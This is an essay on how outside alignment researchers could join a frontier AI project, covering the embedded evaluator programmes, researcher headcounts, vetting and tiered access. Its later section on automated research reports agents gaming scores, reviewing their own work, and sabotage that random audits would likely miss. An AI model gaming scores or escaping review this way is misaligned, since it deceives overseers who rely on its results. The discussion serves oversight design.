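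Apollo Research can send queries to intermediate checkpoints and see relevant code, records of training runs, available reasoning and the rewards the model received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This is much more access than most outsiders have ever had. University researchers who study how faults arise during training have mostly had to work without these materials.

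The access is limited, though, to agreed claims, particular models and fixed periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though it has promised not to do so merely because the information looks bad. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the visiting team. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was less extensive than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

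OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are stricter than Anthropic's. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees on an approved list, though it can suggest names for the list. It must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees are most likely to point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

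Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer had said. This rule protects the company from rumours and errors. Asking for confirmation also lets the company know what the evaluators have heard, which might make employees more careful.

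Apollo will publish two reports and can explain any redactions, including their effect on its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as essential. Readers can then discount the findings for what the evaluators could not see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which presumably restrict what assessors can do for other companies afterwards.

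Several critics think the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation, before OpenAI fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He said the company had overpromised and wanted to drop the commitment quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the fair middle position that the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but the programme doesn't meet the commitment.

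Goodfire is the closest of the four to an alignment research group working with a frontier developer. Its interpretability researchers will help monitor and debug training, and their main audience is OpenAI's staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may still make models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. But a university researcher who wanted to choose their own research question would find METR's terms more attractive, since METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI has selected.

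Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an even narrower job, reviewing the tests that OpenAI applies to its models after their main training. Six weeks may be enough for that, but it would be short for most original research and awkward for anyone who also had to teach.

### What each host asks for in return

The cases differ most in what an outsider gets to see.

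| Arrangement | People | Deepest access | What the host requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US user facilities | Over 30,000 a year | Machine time | A user agreement, and checks on foreign citizens |
| Heilbronn Institute | Dozens | Classified problems | Government clearance, and secrecy about half of the work |
| US government loans | 184 full-time at one agency in 2012 | Whatever the post needs, including classified material | Federal conflict-of-interest rules, and clearance where necessary |
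| METR at OpenAI, August | 3 | Agents' raw reasoning | Agreed questions, and broad redaction rights |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Most of what the company's own risk teams can see | Company equipment, and narrow redaction rights |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | Checkpoint queries, training records and rewards | Approved contacts, fixed topics and redaction |

Heilbronn and the loans to US agencies show that someone can keep a university job while working on government secrets. In both cases the state investigates the person first, and citizens of some countries may be ineligible. AI companies have relied more on controlling the information, by choosing the visitors themselves and then limiting what they can read, whom they can ask and what they can publish. An international project would probably need both kinds of control, because its member states might insist on clearances and it would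 also have trade secrets, which clearances do little to protect.

The two companies' terms also suggest that controls can partly replace one another. Anthropic withholds the architecture but lets METR talk to staff and publish without its approval. OpenAI offers assessors some source code and training records but restricts conversations and topics more tightly. Neither company has announced that it lets visitors take copies of the weights away, and RAND's stricter security levels would rule that out.

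All the embedded evaluators are there to check the host's safety claims. That gives them a strong argument for publishing bad news, but most have limited freedom to follow an unexpected result into another part of the model. Heilbronn reserves half of a fellow's time for research they choose. None of the AI programmes has an equivalent, though an alignment researcher with a career to build would probably want one.

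It is much too early to judge how well the AI arrangements protect secrets. At the illustrative leak rate of one person in a thousand each year, the chance that any of METR's six people at Anthropic would leak in their first two months is about one in a thousand. An autumn without leaks would therefore be likely even if the rules were poor.

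## Could alignment researchers take part from their home institutions?

The case for letting alignment researchers join a frontier project while keeping their employers has five premises:

1. The project needs people it cannot or should not hire.
2. Alignment work divides into parts that separate teams can do.
3. Those teams can do their parts without the power to copy the model.
4. Home institutions can pay, select and answer for their people.
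5. Contributors get enough credit and information to stay.

CERN's experiments meet their own version of all five conditions. An AI project would meet some of them only in part, and it would need outsiders for different reasons than CERN does.

### Whom the project could hire

Most people who do technical safety research work for somebody other than a frontier developer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on LessWrong, counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, a slightly wider field than alignment. Sorting its list by type of employer gives roughly this:

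| Employer | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| University groups | about 130 | 22% |
| Non-profits, start-ups, training programmes and independent researchers | about 330 | 55% |

These are one person's guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Several readers thought they were too low, especially for the big companies. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives a much higher count from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. It found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security work and temporary fellows, yet three of the companies still called its estimates too low. If 373 replaces the post's figures for those companies, the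 total field is larger and frontier developers employ about 42 per cent of it, so most of the field would still work elsewhere.

The project could try to hire these people. CERN could never afford to employ its users, but an AI project could probably afford to hire alignment researchers because there are so few of them. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts ordinary pay at frontier companies at about a million dollars a year, compared with about $50,000 for a postdoc and over $30 million for a few stars. Paying 300 researchers a million dollars a year each would cost $900 million over three years, or at most about 3 per cent of the €30–35 billion that the Centre for Future Generations wanted for its European laboratory.

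Many academics would probably come for less. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers through American employment records. In 2021, the top 1 per cent in industry earned $1.94 million and the top 1 per cent in universities $392,000, both in 2015 prices. Academics who moved to industry for good gained much less than that gap suggests, as their pay rose by 63 per cent relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia.

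If money were the only obstacle, the project could hire most of the people it wanted. But some are useful mainly because they work for somebody else. An evaluator who joined the staff, for example, would be assessing their own employer. Others can't move because of their families or citizenship, or don't want to help build a frontier model full-time.

Hiring from universities also takes away the people who train the next generation. If the project hired a hundred of the 130 people in university groups, it would be well staffed for a few years, but hardly anyone would be left to teach the subject. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cite a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher and note that universities are already losing people. Schneier, in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, argues that scientific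 institutions should not try to compete on those terms. The premise therefore holds, but much more because the project should not hire some researchers than because it cannot hire others.

### Dividing the work

Particle physicists can divide the work of building a detector among a hundred institutes because they agree on how its parts connect. The group that builds the calorimeter needs to know its size, its power supply and the format of its data, and can leave the tracking detector to others.

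Some alignment work divides just as well, and some works better when the teams are apart. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten faults in language models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each fault, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public tests, while one more test was hidden from them. The leading method improved the score on the hidden test for all ten faults. When the agents had only one test to work on, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

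An outside institute could write hidden tests for deception and keep them on its own computers. The developer's staff could not train the model to pass a test they had never seen, even by accident. Several institutes with different ideas about what deception looks like would probably write a more varied set of tests than one team.

Alignment work is harder to divide cleanly than work on a detector, because a method that fixes one fault can make another worse. For this reason, Chen and colleagues had an agent work on all ten faults at once when they moved to a frontier model. A university group that stopped a model from flattering users might never find out that it had also made the model more secretive.

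Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute describe a related problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Before deploying a model, somebody has to combine all the evidence into one judgement of how likely it is to be dangerous. That judgement can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is correct, because the studies rely on the same assumptions. The paper is about research by AI agents, but they say that human research has this problem too.

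This means that somebody at the centre has to see everything, and a committee of visitors who each know one part could not easily replace that person. The project would need a strong in-house team to combine results and retest the whole model after each change, but outside groups could supply many of those results from their home institutions.

### Working without the power to copy the model

Researchers can do theory, behavioural tests and work on open-weight models without access to the project's weights, and they can do a good deal of interpretability by working on activations remotely. In their study, Chen and colleagues also include training methods in the work that can be done remotely, which is more surprising.

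Their main experiments used open models with two to seven billion parameters, small enough for any university. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could supply training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. The best set had around 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

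A researcher could do the same work from home by sending the project a file of 2,400 examples. The project would train a copy of the model on them and send back ten scores, and nobody can reconstruct a terabyte of weights from ten scores. The project would have to limit how often people submitted, partly to save computing time and partly because some would keep resubmitting in the hope of a lucky score, as the agents did.

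However, researchers can learn from scores whether a method worked, but very little about why. They also can't use scores to find faults that nobody has thought to test for, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the problems their approach leaves open. To find those, people have to read transcripts, look at activations and follow up anything odd in ways no interface was built for.

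I think most alignment researchers could take part from their home institutions, but those doing the most exploratory work would have to work on site under the same rules as staff. That group may be small, though it probably includes some of the people the project would want most.

### Whether home institutions can answer for their people

Universities already pay their researchers, so funding them would be easier than selecting them. A physics department hires people for their physics, and its appointment committee doesn't assess whether a candidate would resist a foreign intelligence service. If a department head certified that a colleague was safe to work near a frontier model, that judgment would mostly rest on the colleague never having caused trouble.

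A researcher's home institution may not know who else pays them. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics earn a growing share of their income from second jobs. The true share is higher, because the study's records leave out most consulting. A professor on loan to the project might also be advising one of its competitors.

Many potential home institutions are also tiny. More than half of the active groups in the 2025 count had five people or fewer. A non-profit with three researchers has no security office, no export control lawyer and nobody who could investigate a complaint against the director.

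The project could ask a home institution only to confirm a researcher's job and income, declare every outside interest it knows of, and report any changes. Governments would vet researchers, and the project would control access to the model. Small groups could join through a university, much as companies join CERN's detector collaborations through a member institution.

Institutions would need a reason to take even these duties seriously. The project could suspend every researcher from an institution that hid a conflict of interest, which would give colleagues a strong motive to speak up beforehand. But a university with thirty researchers at stake might keep quiet about one who broke the rules. The project should therefore punish concealment much more harshly than the original breach.

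So home institutions can take roughly the same fairly modest responsibility for their researchers that CERN expects. They cannot vouch for anyone's loyalty, and a project would be mistaken to rely on them for that.

### Credit and information

Researchers who keep a university job have to keep publishing. Academic institutions still produce most AI preprints, according to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026). *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that an academic is the first author on about 80 per cent of the papers academics write with companies.

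AI companies have moved away from open publication. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* describes how Meta, Google and OpenAI once let their researchers publish freely, then shifted their attention to products. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five leading AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Akcigit and colleagues found that academics who moved to industry wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year.

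An outside researcher might therefore earn only a university salary yet face a company's restrictions on publishing. Authorship rules like CERN's would help only a little, because a place on a long author list is no use if the paper is never published. And anyone who got good at working with the project's model could leave to work at a company for several times the pay.

In return, the project can offer researchers access to a frontier model's internals, which a university group cannot buy. An interpretability researcher may value that access more than a higher salary. But the project would have to let researchers write about what they found. It could check drafts only for a few secrets agreed at the outset, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days, after which the researcher could publish.

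The project also has to send information back to the researchers. If a group reports a fault and hears nothing for a year, it can't tell whether the project fixed the fault, dismissed it or found something worse, and it has no basis for deciding what to study next. I expect people would gradually leave such a project even if it treated them well otherwise.

Staff may leave too, even when they have far better access than any outsider. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter suggesting that the organisation found it hard to act on its principles. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes the resignation of David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety report on its Astra model.

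### When AI agents do the research

Chen and colleagues also compared their agents with people. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and looked at the score before trying again. The 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, each had up to eight hours to come up with a method.

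The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. Starting them from a human idea made no measurable difference.

The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the rent of the graphics processors.

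Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair. The human researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The human researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field. Still, it would be hard to conclude from these results that a frontier project needs hundreds of visitors to suggest improvements to its training methods, since agents have already made outsiders much less useful for that work.

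People had to choose the faults and the tests for the agents, though, and the agents were working on problems where a score shows whether a method has succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the rest of alignment research, which has no such score and in which even experts make systematic mistakes. They give several reasons why errors by AI agents would be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

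Chen and colleagues' study shows signs of the last problem. On flattery, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code before each run and made the final decision on suspected cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these were harmless attempts to get a lucky score, and none produced a method that the study reported. But a blind spot in Opus 4.8 could have affected all three jobs, in which case the true figure would be higher.

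Safety studies that share an assumption can be much more likely to all miss the same fault. Suppose three studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent. Now suppose they share an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and that all three miss the fault whenever it is. Each study still has a 10 per cent chance of missing the fault, but the chance that all three miss it is now about 5 per cent, fifty times higher.

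A fourth study that made the same assumption would barely reduce the risk. An outside study that avoided the assumption would cut the risk to about 1.5 per cent, even if it missed the fault 30 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but a mediocre check whose weaknesses differ from those of the existing checks can be worth more than an excellent one that shares them.

Outside researchers could have the same weaknesses as the developer's staff. They read the same papers, often trained in the same groups, and now use the same companies' models to do much of their reading. METR relied on an OpenAI model to review the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. A project that wanted independent checks would need to look for people with different methods and, ideally, give them a different AI model.

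Outsiders also could not check every case. Random checks can show whether a problem is common, but they would probably miss a single disaster. If outsiders read 100 of the 1,601 cases at random, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 39 known cheats. If only one case involved serious sabotage, they would have a 6 per cent chance of reading it.

Overall, I think automation makes outside researchers less valuable as extra labour and more valuable as a check.

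### The case for letting only staff touch the model

If a project can safely let only about 50 people work on the weights, the limit RAND suggests at its third security level, every visitor takes a place from someone who would be there every day. Staff answer to one employer and can accept limits on travel, outside work and later jobs that a professor could not. They also know the system better than visitors do, which matters when something looks wrong at night.

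Another reason to give only staff access is that visitors would take what they learned home after every stay. Epoch AI points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that their competitors have not run.

Automation strengthens this case too. If fifty people with thousands of agents can do what once took a thousand researchers, the other 950 add a lot of risk and little research. Staff also have some power. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies behave better partly because they fear employees will decide the company is the bad guy and leave.

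I find most of this persuasive. A project that cared only about keeping its weights secret should let nobody but staff near them.

But such a project would be checking its own work. Suppose an employee finds evidence that would delay a release by six months. Their salary, their shares if they have any, and their friendships at work all depend on an organisation that would rather not hear it. Some speak up anyway, but those who end up resigning lose their access just when they have a concern to raise.

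Outsiders notice this conflict of interest. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry safety research. One called it "very problematic" that everyone assumes the AI companies must be right because they have the best scientists. An international project would have no shareholders, but its member governments would have spent billions and would want results.

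Outside researchers need more than a separate employer to be independent. If their next visit depends on the project's goodwill, they have a reason to be gentle, as METR's team admitted about its report on OpenAI. To be fully independent, they would need their own funding, the right to choose their questions and publish their results, and access that the project couldn't withdraw because it disliked an answer.

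The two views are fairly easy to reconcile, because researchers can design experiments without having access to the model. Outsiders could write an experiment and staff could run it, while one or two vetted outsiders on site checked that the staff had run the right code on the right version of the model. This would be slow, and very frustrating for exploratory work, but it would add very few people who could steal the weights.

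The number of outsiders the project admits should depend on why it wants them. It would need hundreds to supply labour, though agents can now do a lot of that work for $4 an hour. A dozen people inside might be enough for independent checks, provided they had real freedom.

### Three designs and four researchers

A project could hire everyone. It could instead borrow researchers for, say, a year at a secure site while their home institutions kept paying them. Or it could have tiers, with open work at home, remote study of the model's internals for people who had passed some checks, and a small vetted group on site.

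Suppose the project is in Canada and four people want to contribute: an interpretability professor in Brazil, which is not a member country; an employee of a non-profit evaluator; a researcher at a company that trains competing models; and a doctoral student at a university in a member country, who has to publish to graduate.

| | Everyone on staff | A year's secondment | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
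| Professor in Brazil | Has to emigrate, and may fail the vetting | Keeps her job, but faces the same vetting | Works from home on open models, and remotely on the project's model if the members agree |
| Evaluator's employee | Gets full access and stops being independent | Stays independent if the evaluator sets the questions | Joins the group on site |
| Competitor's researcher | Has to resign first | Goes home to a competitor with what he has learned | Writes tests, and sees no internals |
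| Doctoral student | Has to interrupt her doctorate | May have nothing to publish after a year | Writes her thesis on open models and tries the results on the project's model |

The professor gains the most from tiers. The member states may have no good way to vet somebody who has lived her whole life in Brazil, so both of the other designs could exclude her completely. With tiers, she could at least develop her methods on an open model and send the code to Canada. Letting her study activations remotely as well would be a political decision. If the members refused, she would be doing roughly what she does now, but with somebody in Canada to run her experiments. That is a much smaller role than Brazilian physicists have at CERN, but it's a lot better than being excluded.

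For the evaluator's employee, the contract matters more than the design. A secondment would work well if her employer chose the questions and owned the report, but badly if she spent the year working for the project's own safety team, because she would be checking work she had helped to do. She would also need a waiting period before evaluating one of the project's competitors.

The doctoral student should not need the project's permission to finish her degree. Under tiered access, she could write most of the thesis about an open-weight model and add a chapter on whether the result held for the frontier model. If the project delayed that chapter, she could graduate without it. A secondment might suit her better two years later, when she is a postdoc with some published papers, although too many years without publishing would still hurt her chances of getting a permanent job.

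Tiers would also create extra work. The project would have to build and secure the remote interface, review papers, allocate computing time and handle complaints from people who thought they belonged in a higher tier. Putting everyone on staff avoids this work, so a young project with fifty people might sensibly start that way and add tiers when it had the engineers to run them.

None of the designs works well for the competitor's researcher while he keeps his job. He may know more about frontier models than the other three combined, and his employer has a strong incentive to want him back once he has learned the project's methods. The project could hire him and accept the risk of a lawsuit over trade secrets. It could let him contribute tests from outside, which is safe but uses little of what he knows. Or it could persuade his employer to join, in which case both sides would have secrets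 at risk and some reason not to misuse the other's.
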